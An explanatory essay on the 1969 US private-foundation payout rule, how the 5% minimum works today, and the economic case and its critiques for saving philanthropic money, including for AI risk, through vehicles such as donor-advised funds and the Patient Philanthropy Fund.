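# The US foundation payout rule of 1969 and the case for saving philanthropic money for AI risk

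## What the 1969 law required and how the payout rule works today

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Most private foundations in the United States must spend a minimum amount on charity each year, now about 5% of their investment assets, or pay a penalty tax. Congress created this payout rule in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, as section 4942 of the tax code.

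The payout rule hinders donors who would rather save. Patient philanthropists, led by the economist Philip Trammell, argue that some charitable money will do more good if donors invest it for a long time before spending it. Other writers have since asked whether the same is true of money meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. How much the rule hinders these donors depends on its details, and popular accounts get some of them wrong, including what Congress enacted in 1969.

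### What a private foundation is

American tax law separates private foundations from public charities, such as churches, universities and groups that raise money from many donors. Foundations face stricter rules because their base of support and control is narrow, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) report *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026). Typically, one family supplies the money and chooses the board.

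Donors and foundations both get tax relief. A donor can deduct the gift from taxable income, though on less generous terms than for a gift to a public charity, and money left to a foundation at death is exempt from estate tax. The foundation pays no income tax on its earnings, only an excise tax, which has been a flat 1.39% of net investment income since 2020. So the government loses revenue when the gift is made, but charities may not benefit until the foundation decides to spend the money.

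About 91% of the foundations that filed returns for 2022 were "nonoperating", meaning they mainly make grants to other charities. The rest, such as museums with a single rich founder, do charitable work themselves. These operating foundations must meet separate spending tests to qualify for that status and are exempt from the section 4942 penalty tax.

### From "unreasonable" savings to a yearly minimum

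Congress first acted against hoarding in 1950. The House voted to tax whatever investment income a foundation kept, but the Senate Finance Committee removed the provision. Under the compromise that followed, a foundation lost its tax exemption if the income it had saved up was "unreasonable" in amount or duration. Troyer, in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000), calls the 1950 restrictions quite modest. He worked on the later reform as a Treasury lawyer, so he is well placed to judge them but not neutral. The 1950 standard was hard to administer, and it covered only income that a foundation had actually received, so a foundation whose shares paid no dividends could comply by giving nothing.

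Wright Patman, a populist congressman from Texas, began examining foundations in 1961. He ran a subcommittee of one and, by the Rockefeller Archive Center's account, produced more than 5,000 pages of reports on foundations' wealth and the tax revenue they cost. He influenced the law less than this output suggests. Troyer recalls that much of Congress detested Patman, and that a senior congressional aide warned the Treasury that crediting him would turn members against its proposals. The drafters reduced his credit to one footnote in barely legible type.

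In 1964, members of the Senate Finance Committee objected that gifts to foundations often "do not find their way into operating philanthropic endeavors for extended periods". Treasury officials promised a study, partly to keep the issue from delaying that year's tax bill.

They surveyed about 1,300 foundations and reported in February 1965. They judged most foundations favourably but singled out some that had built up wealth while doing little or nothing for charity. They argued for a yearly minimum payout because the public gives up tax revenue through the charitable deduction on the assumption that the donated money will be used for the public's benefit, and that assumption fails if a foundation may keep both the gift and its income indefinitely. They proposed that grant-making foundations pay out the greater of their realised income or a percentage of their investment assets, and suggested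 3% to 3.5%. The asset percentage would require a payout even when a foundation's shares paid no dividends, which was common. Of 213 cases in which a surveyed foundation held at least a fifth of a business, almost exactly half had yielded no income that year.

The Treasury rejected a time limit on foundations' lives, but Patman wanted one, and so did Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, who pressed in 1969 for 25 years. The Finance Committee compromised on 40 years, after which a foundation would have lost its tax benefits but could have carried on as a taxpayer. The full Senate rejected this by 69 votes to 15. The Act, which President Nixon signed on 30 December 1969, let foundations last forever provided they paid out some money each year.

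### What Congress enacted, and where 5% came from

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-172* (1969) required a foundation to pay out its net income or a percentage of its assets, whichever was higher, after subtracting certain taxes. Congress set the percentage at 6% for tax years beginning in 1970 and told the Treasury to reset it each year after that, in line with interest rates and investment yields. The Treasury regulation, in Tax Notes' *Sec. 53.4942(a)-2 Computation of undistributed income*, lists the rates that followed, with a more gradual phase-in for foundations that already existed. The Act therefore contradicts the common claim that Congress chose 5% in 1969. Arcot (2026), for example, calls 5% "a minimum unchanged since 1969" in *Philanthropy's best-kept secret*.

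| Tax years beginning in | Minimum share of assets | Same, for foundations older than 27 May 1969 | Net income as a second minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | 6% | none | yes |
| 1972 | 5.5% | 4.125% | yes |
| 1973 | 5.25% | 4.375% | yes |
| 1974 | 6% | 5.5% | yes |
| 1975 | 6% | 6% | yes |
| 1976–81 | 5% | 5% | yes |
| 1982 onwards | 5% | 5% | no |

Congress fixed the rate at 5% in October 1976, with effect from tax years beginning that year. It dropped the income test in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, with effect from 1982. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015) confirm both changes. (The same notes put the 1970 rate at 7%, but the Act and the regulation both have 6%.)

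For a donor who wants to save, the 1981 change probably matters more than the drop from 6% to 5%. Net income under the Act included interest, dividends and short-term gains, but not long-term capital gains. A foundation with $1 billion in bonds yielding 8% therefore had to pay out about $80 million a year and could keep none of it to offset inflation. Under the current rule, it would have to pay out a little under $50 million and could reinvest the rest.

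### The rule today, for a foundation with $1 billion

For example, a foundation might hold $1 billion in listed shares, bonds and cash, have no debts, and use the calendar year as its tax year.

The foundation first works out which assets to include. All its investments count, whether or not they produce income, so unrealised gains raise the minimum payout. Assets used directly for charity, such as a research laboratory or paintings on public display, do not count, but an office where staff manage the endowment counts as an investment. Donors' unpaid pledges are also excluded, as are "program-related investments", which the IRS defines in its instructions for 2025 returns as those made primarily for a charitable purpose, with no substantial aim of earning a return. An example is a low-interest loan to another charity. If the foundation had borrowed to buy investments, it would subtract the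 debt.

The foundation must then value these assets. It values listed securities every month and uses the average over the year, so a jump in the market in December has little effect. It must value most other assets, including shares in unlisted companies, once a year, but it can use an independent appraisal of land and buildings for five years. If selling a large block of shares would depress the price, the foundation may take up to 10% off the block's market value.

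Suppose the average is $1 billion. The regulation treats 1.5% of that, $15 million, as cash the foundation needs for its charitable work, which leaves $985 million. Five per cent of $985 million is $49.25 million. The foundation may subtract the excise tax on its investment income, which is $556,000 if it earned $40 million net. The result is the "distributable amount", about $48.7 million, or 4.87% of the portfolio. If a borrower had repaid an earlier charitable loan during the year, the foundation would have to add the repayment to this figure, because the loan counted as spending when the foundation made it.

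A foundation has until the end of the following tax year to pay out the required amount, so the deadline for 2026 is 31 December 2027. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* describes a family foundation that ends its tax year in June 2022 $50,000 short and has until June 2023 to make up the difference. Payments count first toward the previous year's shortfall, so a foundation can stay a year behind indefinitely. A new foundation can therefore delay its first payments until near the end of its second year, though it gains that year of delay only once.

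Only "qualifying distributions" count towards the $48.7 million. These generally include grants to public charities, the foundation's own charitable work, program-related investments, property bought for charitable use, and reasonable administrative costs. The cost of overseeing investments does not count, as Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* points out. Pledges count only once the foundation pays them. A grant to another nonoperating foundation, or to a charity that the donor foundation or its insiders control, qualifies only if the recipient spends it by the end of its following tax year. This prevents a foundation from meeting the requirement just by moving money to a sister foundation. An ordinary grant to an independent public charity has no such condition, even if the charity holds the money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends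 later grants.

The rule leaves some room for saving. A foundation can count money toward its payout now if it will spend the money on a specific project within 60 months, which is called a set-aside. It must either satisfy the IRS that the project will go better this way than with immediate payment, or pass a test based on its cash spending. The cash test suits new foundations. In the four years after the year it is created, a foundation needs to pay out only 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of each year's required amount in cash, if it sets aside the rest for named projects. If the foundation stays the same size, it can defer half of its payout over those four years, or close to $100 million for a foundation like this one. But the money must have a project from the start, so a foundation cannot use a set-aside as a general reserve for opportunities nobody has thought of yet.

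Spending above the minimum counts toward the required payouts of the next five years. If the foundation pays out $60 million for 2026, it exceeds the minimum by $11.3 million and, at the same size, would owe only $37.4 million for 2027. A foundation may therefore give more early and less later, but it may not postpone ten years of required payouts and make them all at the end.

The foundation also cannot treat the penalty as a fee for waiting. Suppose that on 1 January 2028 it still has not distributed $10 million of the 2026 amount. It owes a tax of 30%, or $3 million, and according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, the charge recurs for each year or part of a year that the shortfall lasts. If the foundation has not distributed the money within 90 days of a notice from the IRS, it owes a further tax of 100% of whatever remains. It must still distribute the missing $10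 million on top of these taxes. The IRS can cancel the 30% tax if the foundation had a reasonable excuse and has corrected the failure. The rate was 15% until Congress doubled it in 2006.

### What foundations pay out

The newest official figures, which the IRS published in March 2026, are for tax year 2022. That year, the median nonoperating foundation made qualifying distributions equal to 5.71% of the assets that count for the rule.

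On average, foundations grant more than 5% of their assets. In tax year 2020, they granted $92.3 billion against assets of $1.27 trillion, or 7.3%, according to IRS totals. This ratio is cruder than the legal one because it includes all assets and excludes spending other than grants, but it fits the figure of about 7% that commentators often quote. It is puzzling that the average is this high when several of the largest foundations report less than 5%.

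The average is high partly because some foundations pay out far more than most. If nine of ten equal-sized foundations pay out 5% and the tenth pays out 25%, the average is 7% and the median is 5%. The Johnson Center (2021) analysed almost 50,000 filings and found that nearly a quarter of US foundations paid out 15% or more of their assets in 2013–2018. A foundation can sustain such a rate for years if its donor keeps adding money. One that receives $5 million each year, grants all of it and keeps $1 million in the bank has a payout rate of around 500%. Contributions made up 66% of foundations' revenue in 2022, so new gifts have a large effect on the totals.

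Large foundations grant a smaller share of their assets than small ones, but the difference is modest. Those with at least $100 million held 68.3% of all foundation assets in 2022 and made 64.6% of grants, so smaller ones granted about 18% more per dollar of assets. In 2020 the large group still granted 6.7% of its assets. The low payers are some of the very largest foundations. John Seitz of FoundationMark, a firm that tracks foundations' investments, looked at the 40 biggest and found five years of data for 36 of them. *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* (2024) reports that 17 of the 36 had an average payout under 5%.

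An average under 5% does not necessarily mean that a foundation broke the law. The $1 billion foundation above owes only 4.87%. If its payments run a year behind while its assets grow by 10% a year, each payment is 4.87% of last year's assets but only 4.4% of this year's, and it can report that lower figure for as long as the growth lasts. Such growth is realistic in a strong market. FoundationMark's estimates, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Coffers Are Full as Pressure Mounts to Increase Giving*, imply that total foundation assets rose by 11% in 2024. Credits from earlier overspending lower the reported rate further. Violations look rare. Cause IQ's *Private Foundation Excise Taxes on Undistributed Income* puts the share of foundations liable for the undistributed-income tax in a given year at only about 2%.

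Payout rates among established grant-makers bunch just above the minimum. ThinkAdvisor's *Most Big U.S. Foundations Paid Out 5% or More in 2007-2009* (2012) describes a survey of the largest foundations in which 46% of those with endowments had average payout rates between 5% and 5.9%. The research group Candid found a median of 5% among independent foundations in fiscal 2025, for the fifth year running. One would expect such bunching if the rule were binding, forcing foundations to spend more than they would choose to, but also if boards had simply come to regard 5% as the normal amount to give. Payout figures alone therefore cannot show how many foundations would save more if the law let them.

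## The argument for waiting and what a forced payout costs

The payout rule only affects donors who would rather spend less than 5% a year, perhaps 1% or 2%, or nothing for decades. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, argues that many donors should want to spend this slowly, and that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. A patient donor, in his sense, values a benefit in 2126 as much as the same benefit today, and uses a discount rate only to account for the chance that the money will be lost, be diverted to other purposes or become useless.

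### Why money might do more good later

American shares have returned more than 7% a year after inflation over the past century, enough to multiply an investment roughly a thousandfold, as Trammell told Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*. That figure overstates typical returns because it leaves out countries whose stock markets went to zero, and Trammell uses lower returns in his own calculations. Even at 5%, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in 100 years.

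A larger fund can't do more good if the cost of doing good has risen just as fast. Some reformers go further and say foundations should hurry because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year. The law professor Michael Klausner replied in 2003 that this misuses the time value of money. A foundation earns a return while it waits, so its later grant is larger and has the same present value. He saw the choice as how to divide money between present and future beneficiaries.

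Klausner's point makes waiting as good as giving now. Trammell thinks waiting is usually better, because most people are impatient and their impatience raises interest rates. Economists call the rate at which people discount their own future welfare, simply because it is in the future, the "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP). In an example from *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, this rate is 2% a year and investments return 7%. People are then indifferent between $1 now and $1.07 next year, although making them better off by the same amount costs only about 5% more next year. The other 2% is their reward for waiting. A donor who doesn't mind waiting can collect that reward and do about 2% more good by giving next year. Over a century, 2% a year compounds to a factor of about seven.

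Trammell illustrates this with land. A 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys a plot and sells the lease gets the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the price. If the same ratio held for the following century, the land from year 200 onwards would cost about 1% of the original price. The argument requires only that some people are impatient and that whoever waits has secure property rights, so it would hold even if economic growth stopped.

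Later donors should also know more. Two hundred years ago nobody could have funded malaria nets, because nobody knew about germs. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, objected that a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s might well have funded work on smallpox or nuclear war, and it is hard to wish that such a donor had waited for better ideas. Some knowledge comes only from spending, and Trammell accepts that donors should pay for cheap opportunities to learn.

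Trammell's remaining reason for waiting is that better opportunities may come. He imagines a constitutional convention after a third world war, where one well-placed lobbyist might affect the world for centuries. Even if the next 400 years were all equally critical, a donor could do more in year 350 with a much larger fund. Spending heavily now is therefore justified only if this year or decade is more critical than the ones soon after it. But money is not always useful at a critical moment. Trammell says it could probably have done little during the Cuban missile crisis, when a few political leaders made the decisions.

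The argument from impatience is the most precise of these, and also the easiest to attack. It works best for gifts that raise people's incomes or consumption, because interest rates reflect how people value their own consumption over time. They are a much weaker guide to the future cost of preventing a war or finding a vaccine. The premise that people are impatient, or have a pure time preference, may also be false. Trammell considers this the most likely way for his argument to fail, though he thinks the evidence still favours impatience. Some economists think that what looks like impatience is a sensible response to the greater uncertainty of later rewards. If they are right, the 2% in the example is not a free gain to a patient donor.

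### How fast a patient donor should spend

A formula can combine these considerations for a donor who is the only funder of a cause. Let r be the yearly investment return after inflation and d the discount rate. Let n measure how fast returns to spending diminish. When a year's spending doubles, the next dollar does half as much good if n = 1 and a quarter as much if n = 2.

The donor should save until a dollar does as much good this year as it would if invested and spent next year. A saved dollar grows by r but loses d to risk, so the good done by the last dollar spent should fall by r − d each year. It falls n times as fast as spending rises, so spending should grow at (r − d)/n. The fund must grow at the same rate if the donor is to spend a constant share of it. Since the fund grows at r minus the share spent, this gives:

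**best yearly spending rate = (d + (n − 1)r) / n**

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives an equivalent formula, and credits the original result to Frank Ramsey's 1928 work and this version to Trammell. The payout rule binds when the formula gives a spending rate below 5%.

| Strength of diminishing returns (n) | Return (r) | Discount rate (d) | Best spending rate | Does a 5% minimum bind? |
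|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.5% | 0.5% | yes |
| 1 | any | 2% | 2% | yes |
| 1 | any | 6% | 6% | no |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 3% | yes |
| 2 | 7% | 1% | 4% | yes |
| 2 | 7% | 3% | 5% | just at the limit |
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 5.5% | no |

With n = 1 the return drops out of the formula, and the donor should spend at the discount rate. With n = 2 a high return is a reason to spend faster, because the future fund will be so large that its last dollars will do little good. If n is below 1, the formula can give a negative spending rate. For instance, n = 0.5, r = 5% and d = 1% give −3%, which means waiting another year always looks better and the donor never starts spending.

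Trammell used the n = 1 version as a rule of thumb. In the 2020 interview he estimated that effective altruists, donors and researchers who try to do the most good with limited resources, were spending about 5% of their assets each year. He thought this was "a little on the high side". He also saw about a one in three chance that within five years he would change his mind and wish he had recommended less saving.

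The formula counts all the money the donor will ever give, including future income, which matters a good deal for foundations with living founders. If a founder has $1 billion in a foundation and another $9 billion earmarked for charity, then at a discount rate of 1% she should spend $100 million a year. That is 10% of the foundation's assets, so the payout rule would not bind. The rule is much more likely to bind on a foundation that already holds all the money it will ever have.

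### What a 5% payout costs

After T years, a foundation that pays out 5% each year has 0.95^T of the fund it could have built by paying nothing: 60% after 10 years, 36% after 20 and 0.6% after 100. At a 5% return, $1 billion would grow to about $131 billion in a century with no payouts, but would shrink to $780 million under the rule.

This overstates the loss, since the foundation's grants do good along the way. A fairer comparison is with a donor who would have chosen to spend 1% a year. The complying foundation gives away more than that donor each year for about the first 40 years, then less because its fund has grown more slowly. If most of the good a cause can do falls within those 40 years, the rule has done it little harm and may even have helped.

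Another measure of the rule's cost is the share of the fund a donor would give up to be free of it. For a sole funder with n = 1 who must spend exactly 5% forever, that share depends only on k, which is 5% divided by the discount rate. The restricted fund is worth as much to the donor as an unrestricted fund k × e^(1−k) times its size.

| Discount rate | Share of the fund the donor would give up to escape a 5% payout |
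|---|---|
| 4% | 3% |
| 3% | 14% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% |

So the rule can force donors to spend more than they want and still do very little harm. A donor who would like to spend 4% loses almost nothing by spending 5%. The huge losses at the bottom of the table depend on benefits many decades or centuries away, and on nobody else ever adding money to the cause.

### When other donors are less patient

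Few donors fund a cause alone. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models two funders who want the same thing but differ in patience. Each decides only when to spend a fixed budget, and benefits as much from the other's spending as from their own.

In the simplest versions, the patient funder spends nothing at first. The impatient funder already spends heavily in the early years, so an extra dollar then does relatively little good. The patient funder would like to move some of that spending to later years, but he controls only his own budget. He does best to save all of it until the impatient funder's budget has run low, and then start spending.

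The length of the wait depends on the size of the two budgets. Suppose n = 1, both funders fix their plans at the start, and their discount rates are 5% and 1%. If the budgets are equal, the patient funder starts spending after about 36 years. He waits about 77 years if he has 10% of the money, and about 124 years if he has 1% of it.

The impatient funder can spend even faster than she would alone, because she knows the patient funder will cover the later years. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. The patient funder still does far better by waiting than by copying her, and the gain is enormous when his budget is small.

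Suppose a fund of $100,000 and a fund of $10 billion support the same cause, and both earn 5% a year. The large fund pays out 5% a year, so its size and spending stay roughly level, and an extra dollar for the cause will do about as much good in 100 years as it does now. If the small fund waits, each of its dollars will grow to $131 in that time, or about $48 in expectation if the fund has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. If it paid out 5% a year like the large fund, each dollar would provide 5 cents a year for an expected 100 years, or $5 in total. Waiting therefore does nearly ten times as much good, so the small funder would give up about 90% of his money to be allowed to wait. Over 200 years the ratio is about 460, and he would give up 99.8%.

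He gains from waiting only until his fund is large enough to lower the value of its own spending. The smaller his initial share, the longer that takes, so his willingness to pay approaches his whole budget as his share approaches zero.

Trammell applies the model to legal minimum payouts, which were under debate in 2021. Senators had just proposed the ACE Act, which would have set payout requirements for donor-advised funds. He concludes that such requirements can greatly reduce the value of giving by a patient donor's standards. An impatient donor would judge them differently, and so might a legislator who thinks the public has already paid for the tax deduction. The largest losses also depend on the assumption that a fund can hold its assets safely for centuries. If the funders can respond to each other over time, the model has many possible outcomes, and some are efficient. For example,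 a patient funder might offer to match an impatient funder's spending if the impatient funder postpones it.

In the model, patience is valuable because it is scarce, but some critics think there is already plenty. Rojc (2021), in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"*, points to the trillions of dollars in foundation endowments, donor-advised funds and rich people's portfolios. He argues that even $100 million left to compound for decades would not add much to what today's richest people could give at once. In a disaster, he says, the will to spend the money is usually missing.

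This is a good objection to saving for emergencies that everybody will recognise, such as a pandemic. It is weaker for a cause that few wealthy people care about, since their portfolios won't help it unless they change their minds. Foundations are also less patient than they look. In Trammell's model, a foundation that pays out 5% every year behaves like a donor with a 5% discount rate if n = 1.

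### Whether the beneficiaries would agree

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, asks what poor people themselves would choose. A donor with $10 billion could invest it at 7% for 100 years and then give poor people $8.68 trillion. If he gave them the $10 billion now, they could invest it themselves and end up with the same amount, and they would control the money throughout. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, Bouchard says, that is probably because spending it is better for them.

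Trammell replied that his argument starts from this disagreement. People put too little weight on their own future welfare and that of their descendants, so a donor who cares about all of them equally should be more patient than they are. Another commenter added that if the money were given now, each generation would spend some of it before passing on the rest. A donor who wants to help people alive in 2126 can get more to them by holding on to the money.

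Whether that answer is satisfactory depends on whom the donor wants to help. If the donor wants to help only people alive today, overriding their choices is paternalistic, and Bouchard has the stronger argument. Trammell's reply is stronger for people born in 2100, because they have no say in what their great-grandparents spend. But Trammell still has to show that the donor's fund will serve them better than the schools, businesses and savings that today's recipients would have passed down.

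Bouchard's second argument is that the cost of saving a life could rise faster than the money grows. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion would save about 1,818,000 lives now. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, and saving a life there then costs $7.5 million, the $8.68 trillion would save only 1,157,000. Waiting would save more lives if the future cost were below about $4.8 million. Even on Bouchard's figures, the best time to give might be 20 or 50 years from now. Trammell claims only that some later date is probably better than the present, which could be true even if 100 years is too long to wait.

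### Whether the money would last

Old trusts have a mixed record. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years. As Trammell tells it, Philadelphia spent its share after about a century and Boston invested its share in low-yielding bonds. Holdeen set up a trust to enrich his descendants after a thousand years, but his children sued and a judge let them have the money. Islamic charitable endowments, called waqfs, came to own more than a tenth of some economies and often served their purposes for a long time, but they eventually lost most of their wealth to expropriation or war.

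Trammell guessed, from a cursory survey of institutions that had clear values and were meant to last, that about 0.5% a year drifted from their purpose or lost their assets, which implies an average life of 200 years. His estimate is probably optimistic, because endowments that failed quickly leave fewer records. But uncertainty about the rate helps his case. If the risk of failure is certainly 1% a year, a fund has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the chance is 51%, because the fund is certain to last if the risk is zero.

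Lempel raised the harder problem that the risk may grow with the fund. A trust that owned a visible share of the economy would attract people seeking its money and hostile legislators, and Trammell conceded that this was a concern. Congress's treatment of foundations in 1969 was a mild example of such hostility. Bouchard thinks governments would almost certainly outlaw patient philanthropy if it grew as its supporters hope, and that it would endanger democracy if they did not.

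The payout rule binds across a wide range of failure rates, though. With n = 1, it stops binding only when the total discount rate reaches 5%, which corresponds to an average life of 20 years, and many foundations have lasted much longer than that. A failure rate of 2% instead of 0.5% would leave the rule binding but cut its cost from nearly the whole fund to less than half.

A fund that survives can also end up serving the wrong people. After the founder dies, trustees may keep a foundation going for their own salaries or prestige, and they don't have to persuade new donors, as they would if they had spent the endowment and needed to raise more. This is one of the better reasons for making foundations pay out, but it doesn't obviously favour a yearly minimum. Jaag (2026), in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, models a board that values its foundation's survival for its own sake and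 finds that the founder can do better by fixing an end date. If later trustees share the founder's aims and nobody else's behaviour depends on the foundation's lifespan, leaving the trustees free to decide is at least as good.

Jaag treats how long a foundation lasts and how fast it pays out as separate choices. A foundation with a closing date can hold its money back until a project is ready, and a permanent one can spend heavily in a good year. An end date 50 years away would limit what self-interested trustees could do and still let a patient donor save for most of that time. The payout rule prevents that saving and doesn't limit the trustees, who can stay in office indefinitely as long as they pay out 5%. The Senate voted down a similar end date, the 40-year limit, in 1969.

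## Ways of saving that the rule does not reach

The payout rule applies to private foundations, not to charitable saving in general. A donor who wants to wait 30 or 100 years can put the money elsewhere, but gives up some tax relief or control by doing so.

| Where the money sits | Tax relief | Who decides | Required payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Deduction now, on less generous terms; 1.39% tax on investment income | A board the donor chooses | About 5% a year |
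| Donor-advised fund | Deduction now; generally no tax on growth | The sponsoring charity, on the donor's advice | None |
| Endowed public charity | Deduction now; usually no tax on growth | The charity's own board | None |
| Company or personal account | No deduction until the donor gives; tax on growth | The donor | None |
| English charity | Usually no US deduction for a direct gift; little or no tax on growth | Its trustees | No percentage, but a limit on how long a trust can save its income |

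A donor-advised fund is the easiest substitute. A public charity, known as the sponsor, opens an account for the donor, who deducts her gift at once and can recommend grants next month or in 40 years. But the sponsor must keep exclusive legal control over the money, as the wealth manager Greenleaf Trust (2026) points out. Sponsors usually follow donors' advice because they want more gifts, but a donor planning for 2126 has to trust the sponsor to respect her wishes long after her death.

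A university or other endowed public charity can also save indefinitely. But a public charity usually needs broad public support, so a single rich donor can't simply turn her foundation into one. If she gives to an existing charity, its board decides when to spend. If she keeps the money in a company or personal account, she has full control, but nothing commits it to charity if she or her heirs change their minds.

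### Meeting the 5% with a grant to a donor-advised fund

A donor can keep an existing foundation and still use a donor-advised fund. If the foundation must pay out $48.7 million for the year, it can give that sum to the fund's sponsor, and the money can stay invested in the account. The whole gift counts towards the 5% payout requirement, as long as the foundation and its insiders don't control the sponsor.

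The Council on Foundations' *What Counts as a Qualifying Distribution?* also lists grants to some "supporting organizations", charities that exist to support other charities, as not qualifying. Neither restriction affects an ordinary gift to a large national sponsor.

This is still legal. The Biden administration proposed limits in its budgets, as Deloitte describes, but Congress did not adopt them. Bella DeVaan and Chuck Collins want the practice to end, but in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Prospects for Increased Foundation Payout in 2026* (November 2025), they wrote that even this "commonsense" change would not pass.

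*Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, from the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, calls such transfers legal but rare. That suggests most boards don't mind the payout rule much, since a board that did could avoid it by writing one cheque a year. But some may hold back because they dislike giving up legal ownership of the money or worry about how the transfer would look on the foundation's public tax return.

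### What each route is worth over 30 years

Suppose a donor has $1 of income to save for charity, and investments return 7% a year. In a donor-advised fund, the dollar grows to $7.61 after 30 years, or about $6.55 if the sponsor charges 0.5% a year. In an account that pays the 21% US corporate tax rate on all its gains every year, it grows to $5.03. In a foundation that pays out 5% every year, it grows to $1.63.

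The taxed figure is too high because it ignores the deduction. If a deduction saves the donor 35 cents per dollar, without one she has 65 cents to invest, which grows to $3.27. She can still take a deduction when she gives, and if she has enough taxable income by then, the tax saving lets her raise the gift to $5.03. A very large gift may exceed the yearly deduction limits. According to the legal summary site PolicyRisk, these are 60% of income for cash and 30% for appreciated property, and the donor has five years to deduct the excess.

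A personal account can grow faster than it would if its returns were taxed at 21% each year. Individuals owe tax on a rise in share prices only when they sell, and they avoid it if they donate the shares. If dividends make up 1.5 percentage points of the 7% return and the donor pays 24% tax on them, her dollar grows to $6.89, provided she can use the whole deduction at the end.

The foundation's $1.63 does not include the $2.06 of grants it made along the way. How much those grants matter depends on how quickly the cost of doing good rises. If it rises by 5% a year, as in Trammell's example of impatience, $1 in year 30 does as much good as 23 cents today.

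| Vehicle | Fund after 30 years | Grants before then | Total good done, in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund, no fees | $7.61 | none | $1.76 |
| Personal account of shares, full deduction at the end | $6.89 | none | $1.59 |
| Private foundation paying out 5% | $1.63 | $2.06 | $1.37 |
| Account taxed yearly at 21%, full deduction at the end | $5.03 | none | $1.16 |
| Personal account of shares, no deduction | $4.48 | none | $1.04 |
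| Account taxed yearly at 21%, no deduction | $3.27 | none | $0.76 |

So the donor-advised fund does about 28% more good than the foundation, a much smaller gap than the one between $7.61 and $1.63. The foundation also does more good than the heavily taxed account, so escaping the payout rule isn't reason enough for a donor to give up her tax relief, at least for a 30-year wait. Over a century, the donor-advised fund does about four times as much good as the foundation, if the fund survives that long.

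A foundation that sends its 5% to a donor-advised fund every year gets nearly the same result as one with no payout rule. After 30 years, the foundation holds $1.63 and the fund holds $5.98, for a total of $7.61 before fees and the small excise tax.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a London charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021 with about $1 million from its first donors. The fund is a trust within the UK charity, so the US payout rule doesn't apply to it. It aims to save money for large grants that improve the long-term future, to be made when the best opportunities arise. Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) says these opportunities may be "years, decades, or even centuries ahead".

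The fund invests in a low-cost global share index. By late 2024, £1.52 million of donations had grown to £1.99 million, according to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024). The same review opens with the claim that waiting could multiply a gift by 750,000, which is what 7% annual growth produces over 200 years if nothing interrupts it.

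The fund now has $3.25 million invested, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It makes one small grant a year to keep its managers in practice. In 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and its four grants since 2022 total about $12,000. A US foundation of the same size would have to pay out roughly $158,000 every year. A quiet year may be a sign that the plan is working, as the fund's 2025 report suggests, but it could also mean that the managers overlooked a good opportunity.

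Founders Pledge is the fund's sole trustee, and a committee of five, including Trammell, manages it. The original proposal, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020), named expropriation and drifting values as the main threats to the money. It suggested a fixed legal objective, trustees who share the fund's values, an orderly way to replace them, and perhaps a separate legal entity. It would also have allowed early spending if the risk of expropriation rose sharply.

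The fund is still some way from becoming a separate entity. Founders Pledge plans to make it independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. Five years of growth at 7% would turn $3.25 million into about $4.6 million, so the fund needs new donors. Some donors have become less patient because they expect advanced AI sooner, and Founders Pledge now advises people with that worry to split their money between this fund and more immediate giving. According to *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Giving What We Can stopped recommending the fund because it now lists only charities backed by evaluators it has investigated.

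English law limits how long a charitable trust can save its income, though it has no 5% minimum and, as Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2025) explains, no special legal form for foundations. Under section 14 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, such a trust's power to save income normally ends after 21 years. The Act's official notes give the main alternative, a power that ends when the person who created the trust dies. A court or the Charity Commission can also authorise a longer period. If the Patient Philanthropy Fund relies on an ordinary power dating from 2021, it will have to start spending its income around 2042.

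This limit is much looser than the American one because it covers only income, such as dividends and interest, not rises in share prices. If a trust earns 7% a year, of which 2 percentage points are dividends, and spends the dividends from year 22 onwards, then after a century it has 23% of what it would have had if it had spent nothing. A foundation that pays out 5% throughout has 0.6%. Bermuda's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* goes further and lets charitable trusts save income forever.

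### The case for a deadline

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, calls donor-advised funds "a scandal" in Asterisk's July 2026 debate, *What should we do about all this AI money?* The donor gets the full tax benefit at once, but the money may sit in the account for decades while the sponsor earns fees. A fundraiser's 2026 blog post, *The Twenty Five Year DAF*, describes a financial adviser who routinely spreads clients' grants over 25 years and had never thought to ask what charities could do with the money sooner.

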